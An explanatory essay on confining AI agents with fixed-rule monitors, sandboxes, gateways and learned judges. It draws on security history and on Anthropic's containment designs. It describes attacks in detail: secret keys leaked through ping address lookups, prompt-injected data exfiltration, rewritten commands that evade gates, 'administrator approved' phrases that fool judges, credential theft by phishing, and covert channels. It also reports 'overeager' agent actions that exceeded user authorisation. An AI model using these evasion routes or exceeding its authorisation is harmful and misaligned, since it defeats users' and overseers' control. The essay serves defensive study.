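# Confining AI agents to environments that simple monitors can fully observe

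## What it would mean for a simple monitor to see everything an agent does

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, code or a computer screen. It edits files, runs programs and sends messages itself, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to act on. An agent often works through hundreds of steps that nobody reviews. Agents make mistakes and outsiders can manipulate them, so whoever deploys one needs a way to stop a bad action before it does damage.

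One proposal is to deploy an agent in a domain only if a simple monitor covers every effect the agent can have there. A domain is a set of tasks together with the systems, data and tools the agent can reach while doing them. An effect is a change the agent makes outside its own working space, such as a sent message, a changed file or a network request. A simple monitor is a program of fixed, human-readable rules that allows or blocks effects and contains no trained model. It covers an effect if the effect must pass through it. Where nobody can build such a monitor, the agent would be kept out, or its job narrowed until somebody can. People disagree about whether this should be policy.

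### A bug, a package and the basic terms

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web application's login code. The agent reads the code, edits two files and runs the tests. It finds that the fix needs a newer version of a library, so it installs that version as a package from a public registry, an online store of reusable code. The edits and the requests to the registry are effects, but scratch files that the agent makes and throws away are not. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026), a design for monitoring coding agents, makes the same distinction by counting an outgoing operation as an effect if releasing it makes it observable from outside the agent's environment.

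The agent would normally work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks it can reach. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models in sandboxes, sorts isolation by what it limits: the tools a model can use, its ability to break into the host machine, and its contact with other systems over the network. Limiting what may leave over the network is called egress control. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, gives a typical example. By default, its sandboxes block direct outbound traffic and leave open only a tunnel back to the training system and a proxy server that fetches software packages. The model can see and unset the settings that direct its programs to the proxy, so the network itself has to block the traffic.

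An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else refused. A permitted action can still leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, recounts an attack on a coding agent that could run the command "ping" without approval. Ping tests whether a machine is reachable, but first it looks up the machine's address from its name. The attacker got the agent to put secret keys into that name, so the lookup request leaked them.

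The attack began with a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged one very close to the bug-fixing case. They told an agent to download and build a program whose introductory file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent then read a system file listing the machine's user accounts and sent it to a collection server, using a command that looked like a step in the build.

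Many defences rely on a learned monitor, a trained model that judges whether an agent's actions are acceptable. Such a model can make mistakes. Some defences combine a learned monitor with fixed rules. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, uses a fixed profile to decide common requests and passes the rest to a language model.

### Fifty years of confinement

The problem is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The attacker it had in mind was a legitimate user who could write programs. The report proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised uses. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every such attempt, and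 be small enough to analyse and test completely. A commercial operating system of the day failed all three requirements. Its memory check was off while most of the supervisor program ran, the supervisor and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had repeatedly broken in.

Anderson's report also contains an early form of the trade-off behind the proposal, which is to limit what users can do in order to make the system easier to secure. Anderson judged that existing machines could support a secure query system as long as users could only run queries, but that nobody could certify the system as secure once users could program. That judgment applied to the machines of 1972, and isolation has improved a great deal since. Still, the bug-fixing agent is the harder case, because its job is to write and run programs.

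Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) examined how a program might leak data it had properly received. A customer gives data to a service program and wants to be sure the program cannot pass it to the program's owner. The customer can notice wrong results, but there is generally no sign of a leak. Lampson found that data can leak through storage that both sides can reach, through legitimate outputs such as the bill, and through covert channels, which were never intended to carry information. For instance, a program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a cooperating program running at the same time can read the changes in speed as a message.

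Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop all this, but Lampson called the rule "quite impractical". A workable rule is that anything a confined program calls must itself be either trusted or confined. The bug-fixing agent calls the package proxy, so its confinement is no better than the proxy. Lampson thought that closing covert channels might take a lot of resources, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage could cap their capacity instead. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, takes a similar position. An agent can signal through the timing of its requests, the length of its outputs, the fact that it made a call, or its choice among equally acceptable wordings. Sending requests in fixed time windows and padding outputs to fixed sizes narrows these channels without removing them. Some leakage is hard to avoid even with a strict allowlist.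 An agent free to fetch any one of 1,000 approved packages can convey about ten bits with each choice to anyone who can read the registry's logs. "Every effect" in the proposal therefore has to mean every effect through the known channels, with a limit on leakage through the rest.

Computer security calls this coverage complete mediation, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. Least privilege, another of the eight, gives each program only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder also made the standard case for allowlists, which is that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and soon draws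 a complaint, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

Complete mediation, in which every path from an agent to the system passes through a check, is easier to claim than to achieve. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway, built into an operating system, that checks agents' use of tools. Its author first reported that all 123 paths were mediated, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test counted 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated.

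### Four questions for any deployment

A monitor protects a deployment only if the answer to each of these is yes:

1. Coverage: does every effect pass through the monitor?
2. Judgement: can a fixed rule tell acceptable effects from unacceptable ones?
3. Timing: does the check come before the effect is irreversible?
4. Response: when the monitor blocks or flags something, does anyone act on it?

Any one of these four conditions can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the rule forbids changes outside the project folder, the check comes before each write, and an engineer reads every alert, but the monitor sits inside the agent's file-editing tool. If the agent writes a script and runs it from the command line, the script can change a file outside the folder without the monitor seeing it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap in coding agents already in use,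 where a write that the file tool refused succeeded through the command line. Hempel and colleagues avoid the gap by placing the monitor at the edge of the sandbox, where a write appears as the same file operation whether it comes from a tool call or a script.

A simple monitor that sees every action can still fail to tell which ones are harmful. Suppose a planted comment leads the agent to change the login code so that it accepts an empty password. The change is a write to a permitted file, the kind the developer asked for, so no rule about folders or destinations will stop it. Commands pose the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested a fixed-rule gate that their own company sells. They rewrote dangerous commands in ways that left the result unchanged. The gate recognised all 20 commands wrapped inside another command, but none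 of the three split into stages (download a file, mark it as runnable, run it), because each stage is ordinary by itself. Averaged over eight rewriting techniques, it caught 52%. A rule that remembers earlier steps could catch the staged download, and there is a theory of which rules a monitor can enforce, but detecting the empty-password change requires understanding what the code means.

A monitor that sees every request can still act too late. Suppose it forwards each request immediately to save time and examines it a second later. The agent sends a secret key to an outside server. The monitor's rule correctly flags the request and an engineer cancels the key within minutes, but whoever received the key has had those minutes to use it. Hempel and colleagues point out that a file change can be held in a copy that only the agent sees, while a message to an outside party is generally irreversible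 once sent. *AgentBouncer* therefore intercepts each system call, a program's request to the operating system, before the operating system carries it out. Saltzer and Schroeder considered reliably recording breaches instead of preventing them, but noted that computer systems seldom did this because a clever attacker can erase the record.

Response can fail even when the monitor works perfectly. A developer asked to approve an unfamiliar package may click yes without checking it if it is the fortieth request of the afternoon. In a trial by Taneja and Weber, an agent setting up 53 add-ons triggered 170 holds and blocks, a little over three per add-on, and 85% of them concerned ordinary shell commands. Blocking actions outright removes the need for approval, but somebody still has to review the refusals. In one run, the gate held the agent's first attempt at an installation, then blocked its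 second attempt, which used a third-party mirror. An agent that can retry without anyone noticing may eventually find a route that no rule covers.

### The appeal of fixed rules

The clearest advantage of a simple monitor is that it is fast and inexpensive to run. Taneja and Weber measured a median of 67.6 milliseconds per check, nearly all of it spent starting the checking program. Hempel and colleagues' monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request. A learned monitor adds the delay and price of a model call to every check.

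People can also inspect fixed rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three benefits: a reviewer can explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it, engineers can check the rules against a specification, and tightening the rules never allows something they already excluded, as long as enforcement works. Outsiders can inspect the rules only if they are published. Taneja and Weber's are proprietary, so outsiders can rerun the gate but cannot read its rules.

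Text that convinces an agent that a command is harmless may also convince a learned monitor, particularly since such a monitor can receive text that the agent controls, as Li and colleagues observed in one product. A rule that only compares a destination with a list can't be persuaded. An attacker can still evade it, as with the staged download, and an agent might disable it. Taneja and Weber concede that an agent with command-line access to the same machine could edit the configuration that installs their gate. Rules written into the agent's own instructions are weaker still, and Li and colleagues judge that they meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

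A related argument is that a simple monitor does not share the agent's errors. If the agent and a learned monitor are trained similarly, whatever misleads one may well mislead the other, whereas a fixed rule fails where its author left a gap. This is a reason to expect different failures, but not evidence that there will be fewer of them.

### Observing an action and understanding it

Zheng and colleagues use a bug-fixing request to show how little a complete record can reveal. "Find and fix the bug in the authentication module" reaches the operating system as a series of calls that open files, start a compiler and run Python. Their tool recorded such calls and slowed the agent by only 2.9% on average across three tasks. Yet an agent writing a data-analysis script and an agent writing a malicious program can leave records that look alike. In a staged attack, the tool captured 521 events and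 merged them into 37. A second language model read those events alongside the agent's exchanges with its own model and concluded that the agent's behaviour did not fit its task. Recording the events required no trained model, but interpreting them relied on this second model. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no detection rate.

An agent can cause harm through its answers alone, without producing any effect for the monitor to check. For example, it might finish a task by advising the developer to switch off a security check, and the developer might do so. Hempel and colleagues leave this kind of harm outside their scope, and the proposal has to do the same.

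A simple monitor doesn't need to understand an action's purpose if it only has to check whether the action is permitted, not whether it is malicious. Taneja and Weber's running example is a one-line installer that downloads a script and runs it immediately. A fixed rule can forbid every agent from doing this, whoever wrote the script, but it also blocks harmless scripts. Among add-ons that every scanner in a public registry had rated clean, they found 705 whose instructions called for an action that many operators forbid. They checked 100 by hand, confirmed that 92 called for such an action, and saw no marker of malicious intent in any of the 92. One person reading documentation could miss a competent attacker, but most of what such a rule would block was probably ordinary software installation. The tradeoff looks better when the monitor can tell what an action does from its visible details,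 such as the amount and payee of a bank transfer.

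## An email and payments assistant: which rules a simple monitor can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, develops a theory of enforceable rules around an assistant that sends emails and makes bank transfers. The assistant acts for one user through two tools: send_email, which takes a recipient and a body, and transfer, which takes a recipient and an amount. It has to follow three rules:

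- Privacy: never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- Daily cap: never transfer more than a fixed total to one recipient in a day.
- Revocation: once the user withdraws the assistant's access, send nothing more.

Suppose every email and transfer goes through a gate, a monitor that decides whether to allow each action before it happens. The assistant has no command line or other tools, so the gate can check every action in time to block it. Whether the gate can judge an action correctly depends on the rule. A gate made of fixed rules can enforce the cap and the revocation rule exactly, but not the privacy rule.

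### Five transfers under a daily cap

Suppose the assistant may send each recipient at most $500 a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, starting at zero. When the assistant proposes a transfer, the gate checks whether it would bring the total above $500. If so, the gate blocks the transfer and leaves the total unchanged. Otherwise, it allows the transfer and updates the total.

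| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Sum to test | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $300 to Asha | $0 | $300 | allow | $300 |
| Monday, $400 to Ben | $0 | $400 | allow | $400 |
| Monday, $250 to Asha | $300 | $550 | block | $300 |
| Monday, $200 to Asha | $300 | $500 | allow | $500 |
| Tuesday, $250 to Asha | $0 | $250 | allow | $250 |

The gate blocks $250 to Asha on Monday and allows the same payment on Tuesday, because the decision depends on how much has already gone out that day. This also means that splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't get around the daily limit. Tuesday's payment starts a new counter, so the gate never has to reset an old one.

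The rule works only if the day comes from a clock that the assistant can't set and amounts can't be negative. A transfer of minus $300 would otherwise let the assistant send an extra $300 that day. The cap also applies to each recipient separately, so somebody with ten accounts could collect $5,000 a day unless another rule limits the total.

The revocation rule needs even less memory. The gate keeps one flag, sets it when the user withdraws access, and blocks every later send.

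An operator with dozens of such rules might want software to check them in advance, for example to find any that no sequence of actions could trigger. Ray proved that this is possible for caps and flags like these, although the search can be slow. Once rules can subtract from two shared counters and test them for zero, no software can do this for every set of rules, because such rules can simulate any computer program. The gate could still enforce them one action at a time.

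### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

A transfer that takes Asha's total past $500 breaks the cap at that moment, and nothing the assistant does afterwards can undo the violation. Such a rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point and an observer can recognise it from what has happened so far. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) showed that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties.

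The argument depends on what such a monitor can observe, which is only the steps so far and the step the program is about to take. It has no information about what the program would have done with different inputs or what it will do after that step. It also can't let a doubtful run continue on the chance that a later step will fix the problem, because the program might stop first. So the monitor has to reject a run after finitely many steps, and the rejection has to be correct however the run might have continued.

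Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read yet" state and moves to a "file read" state when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program. The revocation rule works the same way, except that the monitor changes state when access is withdrawn. Several such monitors can run side by side and together enforce all of their rules.

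Not every safety property is enforceable, though. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting a program, because time keeps passing. Schneider also pointed out that the rule about files works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and a large system may have many, some of them obscure. An assistant with two tools has few, but for a coding agent with a command line, the definition would also have to include address lookups, which the ping attack used to get secret keys out.

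### Payments that need a later confirmation

Suppose the user adds a fourth rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The assistant pays Asha, and an hour later there is no confirmation. The rule is not broken, because the confirmation could still come. The same is true after a week or a year. A monitor could never correctly report a violation, so the rule is not a safety property.

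A monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back. *Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress an action and insert it again later. Such a monitor could queue the payment and release it only when the confirmation arrives, so the rule holds even if the confirmation never comes.

This helps only when an action can wait. A file change often can, but a payment may have to go out before anyone can confirm it, for example if the confirmation is the payee's receipt. Ray's gate therefore has no queue. It must allow, block or replace each action as soon as the assistant proposes it, and an allowed action is final. Ray also requires the gate never to let a violation through and never to interfere with a sequence of actions that follows the rule.

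Ray proved that a gate can meet both standards for exactly the safety properties its memory can track. That memory consists of a finite set of states, some stored values, and counters like those in the cap example. The gate may also check a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list, as long as the answers are always right.

The confirmation rule shows why the theorem covers only safety properties. Suppose that in one run the assistant pays and then confirms, while in another it pays and never confirms. The first run follows the rule, so the gate must allow the payment. The two runs are identical up to that point, so the gate also allows the payment in the second run, which breaks the rule after the money has been sent. The gate can't fix this by replacing the payment with another action, because a substitute with a different effect would interfere with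 the first run, and an equivalent one would leave the same problem.

In practice the user would have to change the rule. "No payment without prior approval" and "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" are both safety properties, and the second leaves at most one payment outstanding. Schneider did something similar for a seller who takes money for a service. After a customer pays, the monitor blocks every action by the seller except providing the service. This gives the customer some protection, but the seller can still do nothing at all, so the service isn't guaranteed.

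### Personal data and fallible judges

The cap rule compares two numbers, but no such comparison can determine whether an email contains personal data. A fixed rule can search an email for anything shaped like a card number, but it would miss "the man in the flat above me has started chemotherapy" and block a training manual that prints a made-up card number. The user could instead forbid all email to unapproved recipients, which would be easy to enforce but would prevent the assistant from answering a stranger's harmless question.

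The alternative is a learned monitor, or judge, that gives each email a risk score. The gate blocks any email with a score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (violations that get through) but increases false blocks (acceptable emails that are stopped). For a given set of scores, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, so reducing both kinds of error beyond that limit requires better information or a better judge.

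The trade-off between missing violations and blocking acceptable calls depends heavily on the test. On 60 hand-labelled tool calls, Ray set the threshold of a 7-billion-parameter judge to miss at most 10% of violations. It missed 6.4% on average and wrongly blocked 3% of acceptable calls. Ray also tested judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. With the same 10% target, a 9-billion-parameter judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. This test was harsh because the judges received each instruction without the surrounding conversation.

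Even a low error rate adds up over a long task. Suppose a judge wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable actions, and its errors are independent from step to step. The chance of completing 100 acceptable steps without a wrongful block is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. At an error rate of 3% per step, that chance rises to about 95%. To bring it down to 5%, the judge would have to wrongly block only about one acceptable action in 2,000.

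The same calculation applies to an attacker, who needs only a single miss. If a judge misses 6.4% of violations, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 73% of the time.

Errors on real tasks are unlikely to be independent. A judge that gives high scores to anything medical might repeatedly block a clinic's assistant but never block a travel agent's. Wrongful blocks would then affect fewer tasks than if errors were independent, but each affected task would have many of them.

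Attackers can also target the judge directly. Ray took the 35 AgentDojo instructions that counted as violations and added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. For the other three, including two Claude models, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

Ray also tested judges on a working agent, a small language model run on 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted instructions. Without a gate, the attack succeeded in 45 episodes. A strict gate cut this to four, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The loss was greatest on office tasks, where completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3% even though no attack had succeeded there without the gate. A gate with a different judge and a looser threshold blocked only 12% of calls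 but let 30 attacks through, and its improvement over no gate could be due to chance.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. In a rerun of 389 episodes with and without the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it, because the agent took different actions after a block. A judge's error rates on recorded actions therefore do not show how well the gate works on a live agent.

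### Why one run cannot show that a secret stayed secret

The user might want a rule stronger than the privacy rule, under which nobody can learn anything about their medical appointments from the assistant's emails. Suppose a colleague asks for a meeting and the assistant offers Wednesday. If it would have offered Tuesday had there been no hospital appointment that day, the colleague has learned that something is happening on Tuesday, but if it would have offered Wednesday whatever was in the diary, the colleague has learned nothing. The email is the same in both cases, and so is everything else a monitor could record about that run.

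Whether information flows from the diary to the email depends partly on what the assistant would have sent if the diary had been different. A test applied to one run at a time cannot express that condition. Schneider gives this as the reason a monitor cannot exactly enforce rules about information flow.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. "Send nothing after reading the diary" would keep the diary out of the assistant's emails, but the assistant could not arrange meetings. A less drastic approach is to track provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced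 it. The labels "untrusted" and "sensitive" carry over from step to step, so an email based on a summary of a confidential file counts as sensitive.

This rule can distinguish two identical-looking calls to send_email if one draws on a public document and the other on a private file. It still blocks more than it needs to. If the colleague is an outsider whose message counts as untrusted, the rule would block the email offering Wednesday even if the diary had no effect on that offer. The rule also depends on an accurate record, because it will let the email through if the software fails to record that the assistant opened the diary.

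### Four checks on an airline's booking system

Blocking some of an agent's actions need not make it less useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), a few fixed checks helped an agent complete more tasks in the airline part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a ticket against policy, get no error message and tell the customer that nothing is wrong. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

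The researchers put four short programs between the agent and the booking tools. One allows a cancellation only if the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken permit it. Another checks baggage changes, a third forbids changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before altering it. The programs consult the database but don't call a model. When a program refuses a request, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

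Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check refused something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The share of tasks the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same overall gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The more capable gpt-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that run, and the true gain could be close to zero.

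This is probably because a forbidden cancellation ruins the task for good, while a refusal leaves the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. In one task, the simulated customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The check looked up the booking, so the lie had no effect on it. However, agents don't always find a permitted solution after a refusal. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

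The checks varied widely in accuracy. Judged against the correct solutions, all 161 of the cancellation check's refusals were right, but only 2 of the baggage check's 42 were. A mistake in a fixed rule is repeated every time the rule applies. The checks also let a request through if they crash. That avoids needless refusals in an experiment about task success, but it would be a poor choice against an attacker, who might find a way to make them crash.

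Checks like these are useful only where the tools don't already reject forbidden requests. In the retail part of the same test, the tools do reject them, and extra checks brought no gain. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. The airline result is the only positive one. Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks throughout, and did not find out whether firmly reminding the agent of the rules would have worked as well. Stronger models than these two may attempt fewer forbidden changes, leaving fewer for the checks to block.

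### A refund limit at a gateway

Companies can already buy this kind of check. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a gateway between an agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway evaluates every action that passes through it, outside the agent's code. Operators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions, or describe them in plain English for AWS to translate.

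AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets up a refund tool with a single rule, which permits refunds below $1,000. The gateway allows a request for $500 and denies one for $2,000. It denies anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it.

This rule is weaker than Ray's daily cap because it applies to each call separately. An attacker who tricked the agent into making ten refunds of $900 would get $9,000 without breaking it. A sample AWS rule that limits a money-transfer tool to $10,000 per transfer has the same gap. Capping the daily total would require a trusted component to track that total and supply it to the rule. Neither limit applies to a payment that bypasses the gateway, so the agent must not hold credentials that let it call the payment service directly.

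Even a one-line rule can differ from what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* says refunds must be "$500 or less", but the rule that follows permits only amounts under $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The slip is harmless, and a reader can find it in seconds.

Besides making comparisons of this sort, Cedar rules can now call Guardrails, AWS's filters for message content, according to *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, July 2026). An operator could put a refund limit and a ban on emailing personal data in the same set of rules, although only the refund limit would be enforced exactly.

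## Claude's products: isolation by container, local sandbox and virtual machine

A gateway can check every action of an assistant that has only two tools, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs can take too many kinds of action to list. Its monitor usually has to sit at the edge of the environment where those programs run. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three such environments: a temporary container for the website claude.ai, an operating-system sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code, and a virtual machine for Cowork, an agent for office work.

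All three designs limit what the agent can reach, which caps the damage if it takes a harmful action, while training and learned monitors make such an action less likely. Anthropic puts the limits first because every learned defence sometimes misses. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's own data about its products, but the account is detailed and includes several failures. *How we contain Claude across products* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's article, says that sandboxing products rarely come with enough documentation for outsiders to know how far to trust them, and calls Anthropic's documentation a welcome exception. Anthropic has changed the designs since then, especially Cowork's.

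### A temporary container for claude.ai

Suppose a user uploads a list of expenses to claude.ai and asks for a budget with charts. Claude writes a short program, which runs on Anthropic's servers in a container, a packaged environment with its own files and processes. This container uses gVisor, software that sits between the program and the server's operating system and handles the program's system calls itself. The user downloads the spreadsheet, and the container's files last only as long as the session.

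The program can reach the files in its container and whatever the network setting allows. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists four settings. With network access off, Claude can use only the packages already installed. The second setting allows access to approved sources of software packages, the third adds domains that the customer names, and the fourth allows the whole internet except for a list that Anthropic blocks for legal reasons. By default, personal accounts can reach the approved package sources, and Enterprise accounts have no network access.

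With the network off, the program cannot send data over it, so a fixed rule has little to judge and no outgoing connection to stop in time. However, connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a mail account or a company database, keep working whatever the network setting. A customer who turns off the network but leaves a mail connector on therefore still leaves a way for data to get out. Anthropic warns that with the network on, planted instructions could get Claude to read sensitive data and send it out. The response it advises depends on users watching Claude and stopping it if it accesses data unexpectedly.

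The design rules out a good deal of useful work. Claude can't edit files on the user's computer and has no lasting workspace. Without a network, it also can't install a missing library or look up today's exchange rate. In return, Anthropic mostly faces the familiar security problem of protecting its own servers and keeping customers' data separate.

### An operating-system sandbox for Claude Code

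Claude Code works on the developer's computer, with the developer's files, command line and network connection, because a coding agent is of limited use without them. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask the developer before changing a file, running a command or using the network, so the developer was in effect the monitor.

This didn't work for long. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it describes approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. It puts the approval rate at 97% and reports an experiment in which the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of the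 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers, who may well do better, but developers would have to do several times better for their approval to be a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that replaces most of these prompts with fixed limits. Suppose Claude runs a project's tests:

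1. The operating system starts the command with restrictions that also bind every program the command starts.
2. It refuses writes outside the project folder and a few other permitted places.
3. It gives the command no direct route to the network. The command has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the name of each requested host with an allowlist.
4. The allowlist starts empty. When a command wants a new host, the developer normally decides.

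The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a manipulated agent could send out the developer's private keys, and without the file limit, it could plant a command in a start-up file that the computer later runs outside the sandbox. The proxy looks up a host's address only after the name has passed the allowlist, which should prevent a sandboxed command from leaking a secret in the name of an unapproved host, the way the ping attack did.

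According to Anthropic, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for harm prevented.

The sandbox covers less than the steps above suggest. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, it is off by default and applies only to shell commands. Claude's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it under separate permission rules. Local connectors and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) also run outside it, with the developer's full access. The file-reading tool can get around a sandbox rule against reading a file, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found, which was commands getting around a file tool's limits. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside,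 usually with someone's approval. An administrator can require the sandbox and forbid the retry. To put the other tools under the same boundary, a developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

The retry exists because some ordinary software doesn't work in the sandbox. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, is incompatible with it, and most database drivers fail because they ignore the proxy. A developer can exempt a tool by name, but the tool then runs with full access. If the exempted tool runs a script from the project folder, Claude can rewrite that script to run any code outside the sandbox.

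Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer would copy a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file would contain an attacker's hook. Claude Code read that file at startup, so the hook ran before the developer had answered "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading such settings.

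An internal exercise in February 2026 tested what happens when an attacker fools the user. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the file with the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the 96% rate does not show how often phishing succeeds in general. Defences that check whether an action fits the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction.

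Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network destinations work in such a case. Claude Code's sandbox would have helped, but its default settings could still allow the attack. Commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless somebody lists the files to protect. Connecting to the unknown destination would normally trigger a prompt, but an employee who trusts the email may approve it. A stricter setting blocks unlisted hosts without a prompt.

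### A model as the approver

Anthropic also addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a learned monitor approves or blocks actions in the user's place. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It caught about 83% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give Claude permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

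In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so it seems to be a much better approver than a tired person. But auto mode is still a learned monitor, and Anthropic says in its guidance that it is "not an isolation boundary". When auto mode was new, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans, but left the sandbox, which enforces fixed rules, off by default.

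Neither the sandbox nor auto mode would catch the empty-password change from the bug-fixing example. The sandbox permits writes to the project folder, and auto mode allows edits there without sending them to the monitor, because developers can review them afterwards. When the monitor blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

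### A virtual machine for Cowork

More than 90% of Cowork use is not software development, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. Cowork users reconcile accounts, summarise contracts and prepare presentations, and few could judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that didn't rely on users approving commands.

For Cowork, Anthropic chose a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on a real one. In the first version, from January 2026, the user picked a folder, and Cowork made that folder and a settings folder visible inside the VM. The agent could not reach the computer's other files, the user's credentials stayed outside the VM, and a proxy checked network traffic against an allowlist. The agent loop also ran inside the VM. This program sends the conversation to the model, receives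 the next action and carries it out. No component outside the VM could grant an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies.

An agent that went wrong could still damage the chosen folder. Cowork can limit the damage by making a folder read-only, or by allowing changes but not deletions. A link inside the permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow links before it checks the path. The design ruled out tasks that depend on other programs on the computer, such as querying a local database.

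Anthropic later moved the agent loop and local connectors out of the VM. It moved the loop because any failure during VM startup made Cowork unusable, whereas a loop outside the VM can still answer the user and help find the fault. It moved the connectors because they were hard to audit inside the VM, tended to break when it updated, and in some cases had to work with programs on the computer itself.

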